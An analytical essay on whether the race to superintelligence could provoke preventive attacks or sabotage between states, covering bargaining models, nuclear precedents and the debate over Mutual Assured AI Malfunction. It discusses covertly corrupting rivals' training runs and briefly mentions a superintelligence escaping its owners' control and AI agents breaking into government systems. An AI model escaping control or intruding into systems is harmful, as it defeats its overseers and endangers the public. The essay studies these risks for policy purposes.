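Suppose two states share an income worth 10 this year and 90 over all later years. If they fight now, each has an even chance of winning everything and pays 10 for the war, so each can expect 40. Next year, however, one of them, the leader, will have AI that guarantees victory. It could then take the remaining 90 at a cost of 10, leaving it with 80, and it cannot bind itself today to accept less. The rival can therefore expect at most 10 from next year onwards. Even if the leader hands over all of this year's income, the rival gets at most 20 by keeping the peace.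 It does better by attacking now, although both sides know the war will waste 20.

A smaller shift would not cause a war. If the leader's chance of winning rose only to 60 per cent, it could expect 44 from fighting next year. The rival could then keep up to 46, and this year's income could bring its total to 56, more than it could expect from attacking. If the leader's chance of winning rises from 50 per cent to more than about 78 per cent within the year, the leader can no longer offer the rival enough to prevent an attack.

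Powell's general condition is that what the rising state could get by fighting must grow, in a single step, by more than both sides' combined losses from a war. In the example, it grows by 40, from 40 to 80, while the combined losses are 20. If the same change took 20 years, the leader could compensate its rival gradually, but an intelligence explosion might bring the change in months.

Powell prefers this explanation to the more common one, that states fight because they misjudge each other's strength. States should discover such mistakes after a few months of fighting, yet some wars last for years. Powell also thinks the commitment problem explains wars over prizes that states can't divide. They could draw lots, but the loser would have no reason to accept the result if it thought it could win a war. A strategic monopoly is such a prize, since only one state can hold it.

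### Attacking on a suspicion

In Powell's model, both states can see the shift in power coming. *Peaceful Uncertainty* examines states that must estimate it from what they know of each other's past and present strength. Some still go to war because of a commitment problem, but models that assume perfect foresight predict too many wars.

Uncertainty can also cause attacks that would not happen if states could see what their rivals were doing. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) models a shift in power that results from a state's decision to invest in a weapon. If its rival can see that decision, the threat of preventive war deters the investment and there is peace. If the rival can't see it, the state may be tempted to build the weapon secretly and reveal it only once it is finished. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence that the weapon is being built.

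Debs and Monteiro's example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. The United States said it was acting against Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, but its inspectors later found no stockpiles. Saddam Hussein had little to hide but still had a reason to obstruct earlier inspections, because inspectors might have recorded details of his forces that his enemies could use.

AI is more like the hidden investment than the visible one, since rivals can't see what a data centre is running. Transparency might also prevent war less often than it does in the model, because a threat of war can persuade a state to give up a weapon it doesn't badly need, but a state that gave up advanced AI would lose its medical and commercial benefits too.

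Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe found in *Arms Diffusion and War* (2012) that a new weapon is more likely to cause war if the shift in power it would bring is large, likely and lasting. Their later paper, *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), models a state that watches a rival's nuclear programme through unreliable intelligence. The state can tolerate the programme while a bomb seems far off, but an attack becomes attractive once it estimates that the rival has nearly succeeded.

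For AI, the corresponding moment would be the second of CNAS's four phases. In the first phase both countries are pursuing AGI, in the second one is close, in the third only one has it, and in the fourth both do. CNAS warns that the phases could blur if AGI arrives gradually or out of sight. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, presents this as a strong reason to doubt that anyone would attack. It argues that intelligence on a rival's AI is unlikely to be good enough to justify a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to start one.

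### A rule for when an attack pays

The models above can be boiled down to a rough rule with four quantities:

- q is the rival's credence that the leader will get a monopoly.
- h is the chance that the leader would then exploit it, at the cost of everything the rival values.
- a is the chance that an attack removes the threat.
- C is the expected cost of attacking, as a share of everything the rival values.

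If the rival waits, it can expect to lose q × h. If it attacks, it pays C and still faces the original danger if the attack fails, so it can expect to lose C + (1 − a) × q × h. Attacking is therefore better when

a × q × h > C.

With a and h both at 0.5 and C at 0.2, the rival should attack only if its credence is above 80 per cent. With a and h at 0.9 and C at 0.1, about 12 per cent is enough. The table gives the credence needed in other cases:

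| Chance the attack works (a) | Chance the leader exploits a monopoly (h) | C = 0.05 | C = 0.1 | C = 0.2 | C = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 50% | Never | Never | Never |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 20% | 40% | 80% | Never |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 11% | 22% | 44% | 67% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 6% | 12% | 25% | 37% |

"Never" means that the attack isn't worth its cost even if the rival is certain that the monopoly is coming.

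These numbers are illustrative, but the rule helps to show what people disagree about. Against a nuclear power, most of C comes from the risk of retaliation. If bombing American data centres had a 10 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war that destroyed nine-tenths of what China values, that risk alone would put C at 0.09. A covert attempt to corrupt a model's training might have only a one-in-ten chance of working, but if C were as low as 0.005 and h were 0.5, a credence of just over 10 per cent would justify it. A government might therefore try sabotage at a level of credence far too low to justify starting a war.

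The rule also implies that better weapons for preventive attack lead to more mistaken attacks. Suppose a rival's credences are accurate and it attacks as soon as its credence reaches the required level. It will be wrong one time in five if that level is 80 per cent, and about seven times in eight if it is 12 per cent. In Debs and Monteiro's model, too, more effective preventive wars are more likely to hit states that weren't building anything.

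A failed attack may also anger the leader. If failure raised the chance of exploitation under a monopoly from 50 per cent to certainty, an attack with an even chance of success would never be worthwhile, however small its other drawbacks. It would halve the chance of a monopoly but double the chance of exploitation under one, leaving the rival's overall risk of exploitation unchanged.

The rival may also fear the AI itself. If a superintelligence might escape its owners' control, the rival is in danger even when the owners mean well, which has the same effect as a higher h. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) includes such shared risks in game models, along with misuse and the spread of dangerous systems, and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation. That seems possible if both governments recognise the danger, but a government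 that was alone in recognising it would have another reason to attack.

### If the attack only buys time

Bombs can destroy a data centre, but the engineers who know how to build another one will probably survive. It may also be unclear how much time an attack has gained. After the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, a leaked early intelligence assessment put the delay at a few months, while the Pentagon later put it at up to two years.

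A short delay is worth little by itself. Suppose a government values each year 3 per cent less than the year before. Putting off a disaster for two years then saves it only about 6 per cent of the loss. Even with a and h at 0.9, an attack that gained two years would be worth less than 0.05, so a government facing a cost of 0.1 would not attack however certain it was that the monopoly was coming. If the attack gained ten years, the government would attack once it thought the monopoly about 47 per cent likely, compared with 12 per cent if the attack removed the threat for good.

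Delay is worth much more if the rival can use it to escape the danger, for instance by hiding its missiles better, reaching an agreement or building equally good AI. If it has an even chance of escaping in time, the required credence falls to about 25 per cent. When the gap in AI is only three or four months, an attack that sets the leader back six months could put the attacker ahead, but the former leader would then have the same reason to attack back.

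The rival could also wait for better intelligence. Suppose its credence that the monopoly is coming is 50 per cent, a and h are both 0.9, and C is 0.1. Attacking immediately would reduce its expected loss by about 0.31. If it could learn the truth next year and attack only if the monopoly was coming, it would reduce the loss by about 0.36, because there is a 50 per cent chance that it would avoid an unnecessary war. Waiting is therefore better unless the chance that the monopoly arrives first is more than about 14 per cent.

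The speed of AI progress matters most when a rival is deciding whether to attack or wait. A government that expects the decisive change to take ten years has time to investigate, but one that expects it to take three months, in a laboratory it can't see into, may think it has to act on what it already knows.

### How likely is an attack?

RAND's most detailed study of preventive attack in the race for advanced AI concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that states are more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The study began as a 2025 working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, in which Burdette and Demelash developed a framework of the variables that push states towards preventive war. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, applies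 the framework to three scenarios and reports both findings.

That second finding makes sense because a state that already has AGI knows the technology works. It could also use its AI to find targets and defend itself against retaliation, which would raise a and lower C. Its rival, facing somebody else's monopoly, has more to lose but would have to attack with worse tools and on weaker evidence.

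Mueller gives several reasons why China might not attack. It might prefer to let American companies do the expensive pioneering work, then steal the results and put them to better use, in which case bombing the laboratories would destroy what it hoped to copy. Chinese officials might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI belonging to a private company. More generally, Mueller points out that wars between states have been rare, especially in the past 80 years, even though states have had plenty of reasons to hate one another. Governments usually avoid war when they can see that it will do them great harm.

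A rival's means of attack short of nuclear war are also limited. According to *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. This limit is less reassuring if most of the computing power for the leader's best model sits at a handful of sites.

Delaney is more worried in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* Delaney puts the chance at more than 50 per cent that a country which develops superintelligence alone will gain a decisive strategic advantage. By definition, other countries could not punish a state with that advantage for breaking its promises. States normally keep treaties partly because they would lose trade and military cooperation by breaking them, but that loss would no longer matter to a state that could dominate everyone. Delaney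 concludes that other countries could have a strong self-interested case for attacking first.

A reader who had also studied the question replied that the chance of a decisive advantage was below 10 per cent, because almost none of the weapons people imagine would reliably undermine a second strike. The difference between these two estimates could decide whether there is a war. If a rival sees a 60 per cent chance that the leader will build superintelligence alone, its credence in a monopoly should be above 30 per cent on Delaney's figure and below 6 per cent on the reader's. With a and h at 0.9 and C at 0.1, the rival would attack on Delaney's figure and wait on the reader's. With a and h at 0.5 and C at 0.2, it would wait on either figure, because it would need a credence above 80 per cent to attack.

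Another reader expected superintelligence to look like a harmless commercial product for some time, while its military uses grew slowly and mostly out of sight. The reader thought rivals would react as they did to the spread of computers in armed forces, which nobody went to war to stop. This seems to describe well how governments have behaved so far. It may fit less well after 2026, when AI agents broke into government systems and American security agencies began warning about cryptography.

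Games offer some evidence of how people act when they believe the stakes are high. In Intelligence Rising, a board game about the AI race, players usually form four teams that represent governments and technology companies. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI". The game's developers also found that espionage and cyberattacks were common, and that several teams often reached very advanced AI instead of one winner taking everything.

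Participants were more cautious in the RAND exercise that Predd and colleagues describe, in which China launched a crash programme and a leading American company then claimed to have built AGI. They focused on how the US government could find out what was happening and judge whether the technical claims were true. Neither result is strong evidence about the probability of a real attack. The board game's players risk nothing by starting a war, and they have less reason than a real president to doubt that transformative AI is possible, because the rules make it possible from the start.

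### Protecting, threatening and reassuring

If leaders act on what they believe, the leading country needs to know how its progress looks from abroad. Mueller argues that a rival's expectations about AGI matter more for deterrence than how close AGI is or what it can do. A government can use the same three methods to avert an attack whether the monopoly its rival fears is real or imaginary. Each method changes a different part of the attack rule.

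The country can protect its AI industry, which lowers a. It can harden data centres, hide important facilities, guard its researchers and keep spare capacity at home or in allied countries. Mueller thinks the American industry is already hard to cripple because it is so large and varied. Resilience also doesn't threaten anyone, and Frelinger and Mueller base their proposed strategy on it. But the country must pay for it in advance, private companies may refuse to give up efficiency for it, and an attacker can look for whatever remains unprotected. Protection also does little against very cheap attacks, which may be worth trying even if they nearly always fail.

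Threats of retaliation raise C. The leader could threaten to destroy the attacker's AI industry in return, but a country losing the race might welcome that exchange, since it would give up a weaker programme to get rid of a stronger one. The leader would have to threaten something worse, and the rival might doubt that the leader would carry out such a threat in response to damage to a few computers.

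Deniable attacks are even harder to deter. Suppose an attacker's only loss would come from retaliation, and that loss is 0.1. If the victim is sure to find out who did it, a rival with a and h at 0.5 needs a credence of 40 per cent to attack. If the chance of discovery is only 30 per cent, the expected loss falls to 0.03 and a credence of 12 per cent is enough. Mueller therefore recommends getting better at tracing attacks, which makes threats more believable without making the country look more aggressive.

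The third approach is to reassure or reward the rival so that peace looks better to it, mainly by lowering h. Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as a warning against neglecting this. An American embargo had cut off most of Japan's oil, and its leaders chose war, though they doubted they could win, because they considered decline certain otherwise. Chinese leaders who expected a decisive defeat in the race to AGI might feel the same way.

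These approaches can conflict. A country can't fully protect its data centres and also leave them exposed to reassure its rivals. If it shares its technology, its rivals may trust it more but will also be better able to attack it. Mueller, writing in 2025, did not expect AGI before the 2030s. If the shorter forecasts of late 2026 are right, governments would have much less time to work out how to combine these approaches.

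Mueller also advises the leading country not to oversell what AGI could do for its armed forces, because such talk raises q. The US government has little control over this, since AI companies get more attention and attract investors by promising a transformation. In *Import AI 430*, Jack Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, answers the question of whether the AI race makes war more likely with "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". He sees a dilemma for anyone who advises governments, because explaining the technology fully to policymakers might make a preventive attack more likely, but saying little would leave them unprepared for something that could change the world.

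Silence is a poor solution if rivals can see the technology improving for themselves. A government whose own experts had told it nothing might learn about the technology from a frightening incident and have a few days to decide what to do.

### Russell and the Soviet bomb

Some people called for a preventive war while only the United States had atomic bombs. The best known was the British philosopher Bertrand Russell. From 1945 he argued that the United States should use its monopoly to make the Soviet Union accept international control of atomic energy, by threatening war if it refused. In a speech at Westminster School in November 1948, he described three possible outcomes if Soviet policy didn't change: a war before the Soviet Union had atomic bombs, a far more destructive war afterwards, or submission. Scholars still disagree about whether he wanted a war or hoped the threat would be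 enough. In a private letter that year, he doubted that the Soviets would yield without a war and thought the war would be worth fighting even if it devastated Western Europe.

Russell was right that a Soviet bomb was coming, and American officials agreed with him. In the attack rule, *q* was therefore close to 1. Officials were much less optimistic about *a*, because the Harmon committee had doubted that atomic bombing alone could defeat the Soviet Union or protect Western Europe. If the United States had attacked, it might therefore have lost its allies without ending the threat.

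American officials also expected their nuclear monopoly to last about four years longer than it did, so President Truman never had to choose in 1949 between attacking and losing it. It had already ended by the time he heard about the Soviet test.

Moral objections also mattered, though the rule includes them only as part of C. In August 1950 the secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, said in a public speech that the United States should be willing to start a war to secure peace. The government disowned the speech, and a week later President Truman told the country that preventive war was "the weapon of dictators, not of free democratic countries".

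The American nuclear monopoly of the late 1940s is the closest precedent for a state deciding whether to attack to preserve a monopoly. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* considers this the likelier kind of preventive attack. The United States didn't attack the Soviet Union, even though the Soviets couldn't hit any American city. But the United States had very few bombs, and it expected to keep the larger arsenal for years after losing its monopoly. A state that thought it would lose a permanent advantage might be harder to restrain.

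### Kennedy, Johnson and the Chinese bomb

The United States came closer to attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstruct the debate from declassified documents in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000). President John F. Kennedy was deeply worried that a bomb might make China's leaders more aggressive and allow them to dominate their neighbours. In July 1963 he had his negotiator in Moscow, Averell Harriman, find out whether the Soviet Union would act against the programme or accept American action. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, showed no interest.

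American planners studied air strikes, sabotage and a raid by commandos from Taiwan. Robert Johnson, of the State Department's policy planning staff, made the most influential case against all three. He argued that China would have only a small arsenal for many years and would know that the United States could destroy it many times over, so its leaders would probably remain cautious. An attack might miss some of the facilities, and China could rebuild the rest within a few years, with more sympathy from other countries and a stronger wish for revenge.

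Johnson expected China to get the bomb but thought it would do the United States much less harm than Kennedy feared. The attack rule assumes that the rival stands to lose everything it values. If it stands to lose only a tenth of that, an attack is worth just 0.08 even with q at 1 and both a and h at 0.9, so the rival would do better to wait if attacking would itself lose it 0.1.

He was also right to doubt that attackers would find every facility. American analysts expected the first Chinese bomb to use plutonium and focused mainly on a suspected plutonium reactor at Baotou. But the bomb China tested on 16 October 1964 used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou, so bombing Baotou would not have prevented the test.

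A month before China's first nuclear test, President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let the test happen than have the United States launch an unprovoked attack alone. Johnson approved another approach to Moscow, which also failed.

Governments have attacked nuclear programmes in cases other than China's. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and it attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, shortly before the United States did. All three targets lacked nuclear weapons and had limited means of hitting back. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), a statistical study by Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, found that states were more likely to attack a country's nuclear programme, or seriously consider attacking it, if they had recently fought that country, had very different foreign policy interests from it or faced a highly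 autocratic government there. Each of these conditions would make an attacker expect the worst from a stronger rival, which means a high h.

In 1964, China had no nuclear weapons either, and the United States, which had thousands, still decided that an attack would achieve too little to justify the risks. An attack on American or Chinese AI today would carry a far greater risk of retaliation. But nobody in Washington believed that a Chinese bomb would give China power over the United States, so we can't infer from this episode what a government would do if it expected to lose its independence.

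President Johnson's advisers left open the possibility of striking China's nuclear facilities, which they expected to look at closely if the United States found itself at war with China for some other reason. Mueller similarly argues that in a war over Taiwan, either side might attack the other's AI data centres to weaken or coerce it, even if neither would have started a war over AI alone.

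## Does the threat of sabotage stop a bid for monopoly?

A leading state might decide not to start an AI project if it knew that its rivals would attack the project before it was finished. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) base Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) on that possibility. Under MAIM, rivals sabotage any aggressive bid for AI dominance. Because each great power can do this to the others, none dares to try.

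Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is partly a prediction and partly advice. Hendrycks and colleagues think something like it will emerge by itself, because large AI projects are easy to sabotage and rivals have strong reasons to do so. They also want governments to keep their projects open to sabotage. That advice could be wrong even if the prediction is right, for example if the sabotage started a war.

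### How MAIM would work

A rival has reason to fear the leader's project whether or not the leader keeps control of its superintelligence, and promises don't help much in either case. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to MAIM's critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) doubt that an American assurance of peaceful intentions would comfort Russia.

They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement. Hendrycks gives the example of thousands of AIs designing their successors. Most other uses of AI would remain acceptable.

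A rival that saw a recursion coming could choose from a ladder of responses:

1. Espionage, to learn what the project is doing.
2. Covert sabotage, which makes the AI's training go badly without revealing who interfered.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply.
4. Physical strikes on data centres.
5. Attacks, or threats of attack, on targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect physical strikes to be mostly unnecessary. Starting with the mildest steps gives the leader a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out whether a mild attack is enough.

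The leader could try to protect its project, but Hendrycks and Khoja think this would take too long. The largest data centres use so much power and give off so much heat that they are hard to put underground. Burying one could take three to five times as long as building it on the surface and push the project's cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. Rivals could still recruit some of the project's staff or interfere during construction. They add that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI chips for months or years. A leader that stopped to fix all these weaknesses might lose its lead.

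Several measures would make sabotage less likely to start a war. Governments would tell one another which projects they consider threatening and how they would respond. They would build large data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people. To avoid attacks on data centres that were only running chatbots, they would also develop ways to check what rivals use their chips for, including inspections assisted by AI.

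The most unusual measure is for states not to protect their own AI projects too well. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar vulnerability in 1972, when they agreed to limit their missile defences. Hendrycks and Khoja hope MAIM would hold for some years, until governments could move to an arrangement they could verify better.

### What both sides have to believe

For the threat to work, the rival has to believe five things, and the leader has to think that the rival believes them.

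| The rival must believe that | If the rival doesn't believe it | If the leader thinks the rival doesn't believe it |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence could bring a monopoly | It sees nothing to prevent and makes no threat | It treats any threat as a bluff |
| The project is close to succeeding | It waits, perhaps for too long | It expects to finish before the rival acts |
| It can see how close the project is | It misses a real bid or attacks a harmless project | It works in secret |
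| Sabotage would succeed | It gives in, tries to catch up or considers a wider war | It carries on and accepts some delays |
| The leader's response would stay limited | It is afraid to carry out its threat | It relies on its own threats to protect the project |

A rival that dismisses superintelligence leaves the leader free to build it. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the United States might gain a decisive advantage because China failed to understand what was happening. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney notes that doubts about whether today's language models can become superintelligent seem more common among influential people in China than in the United States. If those doubts kept China from acting, MAIM would fail, but this would matter only if the doubters were wrong, since otherwise there would be no monopoly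 to prevent.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies spy on foreign AI projects, and cyber commands prepare to disrupt them, even when the stakes are low. A sceptical government might therefore already be able to sabotage a rival's project. But someone would still have to order the attack, and the preparations can't deter anyone if nobody mentions them.

The danger may be greater if the rival fears a monopoly and the leader doesn't think it is seeking one. Officials in Washington mostly describe AI as a contest for markets and ordinary military strength. They might not recognise an American company's project as a bid for dominance, and would then see Chinese sabotage as unprovoked aggression.

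Delaney reduces the prediction to three claims, with the United States in the lead:

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70 per cent likely).
- If so, China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months (about 60 per cent).
- The United States then backs down instead of risking a world war (about 60 per cent).

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about a 25 per cent chance that MAIM works as predicted. The other 75 per cent consists of a 30 per cent chance that China never expects to lose its power, a 28 per cent chance that it expects this but fails to act effectively, and a 17 per cent chance that it attacks and the United States refuses to back down. So for every three cases in which sabotage persuades the United States to stop, there are two in which the countries are fighting over AI and neither has backed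 down.

These claims are one researcher's judgements, and they depend on one another, because China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate. The second claim also requires an actual attack, so it leaves out the outcome that MAIM's supporters most want, in which the fear of an attack is enough to stop a bid for monopoly.

### A threat to strike first

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and the victim can see it coming and knows who launched it. The victim's own weapons would survive and would almost certainly reach their targets. Nuclear weapons are very hard to lose control of, and both sides understand all of this. The two researchers conclude that AI lacks four of these features and that the other three are in doubt.

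Hendrycks and Khoja think this is the wrong standard, because MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation. A rival would disable a project because of what it was about to become, much as the United States has tried to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The rival wouldn't have to survive an attack first, and the leader wouldn't need to know who had sabotaged the project.

This answers some of the seven points but raises a different objection. Michael Mazarr of RAND argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. Nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to gain by striking first, whereas MAIM requires both sides to stay ready to strike first.

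There is still a case for adding some kind of threat to the AI race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a nuclear standoff in which a first strike pays only if the prize is worth more than

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π,

where I is the cost of striking, π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, and D is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't. With I = 1, π = 0.9 and D = 100, the prize has to be worth more than about 12. If retaliation would do ten times as much damage, the prize has to be worth more than about 112. Fear of retaliation therefore makes both sides more cautious.

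In the paper's model of a race to AGI, by contrast, the size of the possible disaster doesn't affect a state's decision to race, because waiting doesn't make the disaster any less likely. The threat of sabotage would add a loss that each state could avoid by stopping.

Anonymous sabotage might slow a project, but it is a poor way to threaten a rival. If engineers blame a failed training run on their own mistakes, their government learns nothing about what its rival will tolerate. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack had already compromised it. Sabotage that the leading state suspects could have a large effect. Delaney suggests that if China merely claimed to have tampered with an American model, the United States might be afraid to use the model for military work.

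### Can a rival see the line?

Satellites can detect a missile launch within minutes, but a recursion would be harder to spot because it would take place inside data centres that might have been doing other work the day before. Jason Ross Arnold worries in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that governments would watch chips and data centres and miss advances in algorithms. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a model that needed much less computing infrastructure than leading American ones. Spying would help governments see more, but the other side couldn't easily tell whether the spies wanted to assess its progress or steal its technology.

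Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories that develop frontier AI. Suppose one of 12 begins a recursion, and Chinese intelligence has a 90 per cent chance of noticing it and a 10 per cent chance of raising a false alarm about each of the other 11. The chance of at least one false alarm is then about 69 per cent, and on average more than half of the alarms are false. China could demand stronger evidence before acting, but it would then miss more real bids. Arnold also fears a spiral in which each side attacks because it thinks the other is about to.

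Even with good intelligence, a rival would have to decide when a project had gone too far. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis calls the lack of clear red lines MAIM's major problem. AI is taking over AI research gradually, so a leader could move towards a recursion in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. Training a model to write better software probably also makes it better at AI research, whether or not the company intended that. Developers themselves can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they can improve it considerably after training.

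Abecassis also finds a circular argument in the proposal. Hendrycks and colleagues say the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. But a state that can't detect a violation without inspections can't credibly threaten to punish one. To get the inspections, it might first have to threaten something unrelated to AI.

Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Foreign governments could monitor both more easily. The policy would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI, and it would be closer to a general halt than to a ban on bids for monopoly.

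Hendrycks and Khoja respond that a vague threat can still deter. Nobody knows exactly how destructive a cyberattack on American infrastructure would have to be to bring a nuclear response, yet no state has used one to shut down the American power grid. This is weak evidence, because it isn't clear that any state wanted to shut down the grid in peacetime. Everyone would also notice a national blackout, whereas a government could deny that one of its laboratories had begun a recursion.

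Proponents of deterrence by sabotage expect governments to clarify the limits on AI research by talking to each other, and by making small attacks if talking fails. An early cyberattack would be meant to show the leader that it had gone further than its rival would accept. This could work if the leader connected the attack with its AI research and believed worse would follow.

Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, thinks particular military uses of AI would be easier to deter than its development. Great powers have had little success in deterring one another from building and using hacking tools, but more in deterring specific cyberattacks. The AI developer might also be a private company whose interests differ from its government's. For a Chinese threat to stop an American project, Washington would have to accept China's terms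 and then make the company obey them. Lonergan still sees some promise in threatening the power supplies, data centres and access to chips that AI development needs, which is close to what Hendrycks and colleagues propose.

### How much time would there be?

Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence. Abecassis notes that others think it could move too quickly for a rival to identify it and respond. Suppose the rival needs three months to detect the recursion, decide what to do and attack. It would have nine months to spare if the recursion took a year, but would attack a month too late if the recursion took two months.

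A threat could also make the leader hurry. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr raised this problem in a 2025 RAND commentary, which Mazarr's later essay summarises. A state that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked could use it to prevent the attack. The rival would know this and might strike on weak evidence, because it could lose the chance to act if it waited for better evidence. The RAND researchers feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

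Faster technical progress could gradually undermine an arrangement that worked at first. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two states that review an agreement to pause AI development at set dates. It links what it takes to deter a secret advance to the time available to respond, and treats deterrence as temporary. If each new generation of chips and algorithms shortened the path to superintelligence, inspections every six months might be enough one year and far too infrequent the next.

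### Stopping a project or slowing it down

Sabotage would often only delay an AI project, whereas a nuclear strike can destroy a city. If sabotage corrupts a training run, developers can go back to an earlier copy of the model. According to Abecassis, Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have. In two tabletop exercises about AI, Abecassis often saw American and Chinese players sabotage each other's projects. Both sides made slower progress, but neither stopped.

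This matters because MAIM relies mainly on deterrence by denial, which means convincing a state that its project will fail. Deterrence by punishment instead threatens to make the state worse off even if its project succeeds. Suppose a state values a monopoly at 100, its project costs 5, and its rival is certain to attack. The attack has a probability s of stopping the project and does other damage worth P. The state should give up the project only if

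s > 1 − (5 + P)/100.

An attack that harms only the project must have more than a 95 per cent chance of success to deter the state. If it also does other damage worth 20, a 75 per cent chance is enough, and if that damage is worth 50, 45 per cent is enough. A rival that can't rely on its sabotage therefore has to threaten greater harm, probably to targets outside the AI industry. Abecassis expects MAIM to shift towards such threats, and considers punishment more likely than denial to lead to escalation.

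Rehman and colleagues make a related objection. A state that halts its project under threat loses roughly what it would lose if a rival sabotaged the project, so it may as well carry on and hope. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats would be useful even against a state determined to race. Such a state would have to spend money on protection it could have spent on research, and it might choose less alarming ways to improve its AI. If it ignored every warning, other countries would at least have better evidence of its intentions.

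Delay is also more useful against a monopoly than against superintelligence in general. China could prevent an American monopoly by keeping the American lead small, without stopping American AI for good. One defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, counts the theft of a model's weights as arguably a kind of sabotage, because it also reduces the lead. But if the United States delayed Chinese AI by as much as China delayed American AI, the American lead would remain. Russia, with little AI of its own, couldn't use a delay to catch up.

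### Would the conflict stay limited?

The leading state can also make threats. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative strategy in which the United States would promise massive retaliation for any sabotage, protect its AI projects and make their progress hard to judge from outside. Chinese leaders might then prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. The danger is greatest if both governments misjudge each other, with China attacking because it expects the United States to back down and the United States racing because it expects China not to attack.

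Better computer security could make the conflict more violent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, MAIM would depend on the threat of missile strikes alone. Delaney therefore suggests that supporters of MAIM should not seek the highest level of security for AI companies. This conflicts with another part of Hendrycks and colleagues' strategy, keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists, because it would be hard to leave a project open to disruption by foreign governments while closing it to everyone else.

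Barnett and Scher say that a stable arrangement requires each side to have enough ability to see and sabotage the other's projects. A state that was losing that ability might attack while it still could. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

A threat also has to come with some reassurance. Lonergan cites the economist Thomas Schelling's point that a state has no reason to comply if it expects punishment anyway. An American government that slowed its AI projects and admitted Chinese inspectors would want to know that China wasn't using what the inspectors learned to choose targets. It would also want China to slow down. Delaney thinks China would probably agree to limits on its own AI if it were worried enough to attack. But Delaney also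 thinks the United States would probably escalate if China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own.

Hendrycks and Khoja's broadest reply is that most of these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist even if nobody had thought of MAIM. Frightened rivals would still consider sabotage, they argue, but without agreed warnings or a plan to limit it. The RAND critics called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", but Hendrycks and Khoja apply that description to the pursuit of total dominance and regard sabotage as self-defence.

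The reply is persuasive if rivals are already likely to attack. If they aren't, a public doctrine of sabotage might make them more willing to attack, and might turn an ordinary training run into a reason for war. Mazarr thinks superintelligence will emerge through many small steps, and in some fields long before others, so no single moment will offer absolute power. He wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI, and he wants to make both AI infrastructure and society more resilient.

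If Mazarr is right about gradual progress, MAIM would create a risk of war to prevent something unlikely. But if an intelligence explosion could produce an overwhelming lead within months, resilience might not be enough, since the leader could use its AI to defeat the defences its rivals had prepared.

### What has changed since 2025?

Early in 2026 Mazarr wrote that neither the United States nor China seemed to be thinking about AI the way MAIM predicts. A government could have adopted MAIM privately, but a secret threat wouldn't deter anyone.

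Abecassis asked in April 2025 why states weren't already using threats or sabotage, beyond export controls, to stop one another's AI progress. The simplest explanation is that their leaders didn't think a monopoly was likely enough or close enough to justify them. Some sabotage may also have happened in secret.

AI research has since moved closer to the automation that Hendrycks and colleagues want to deter. METR's 2026 study of Anthropic found that AI was already speeding up the company's work, though people still took part. A rival that had decided to act only against fully automated research would have had no reason to attack. It would have had to track how much of the work people still did and decide when that was too little.

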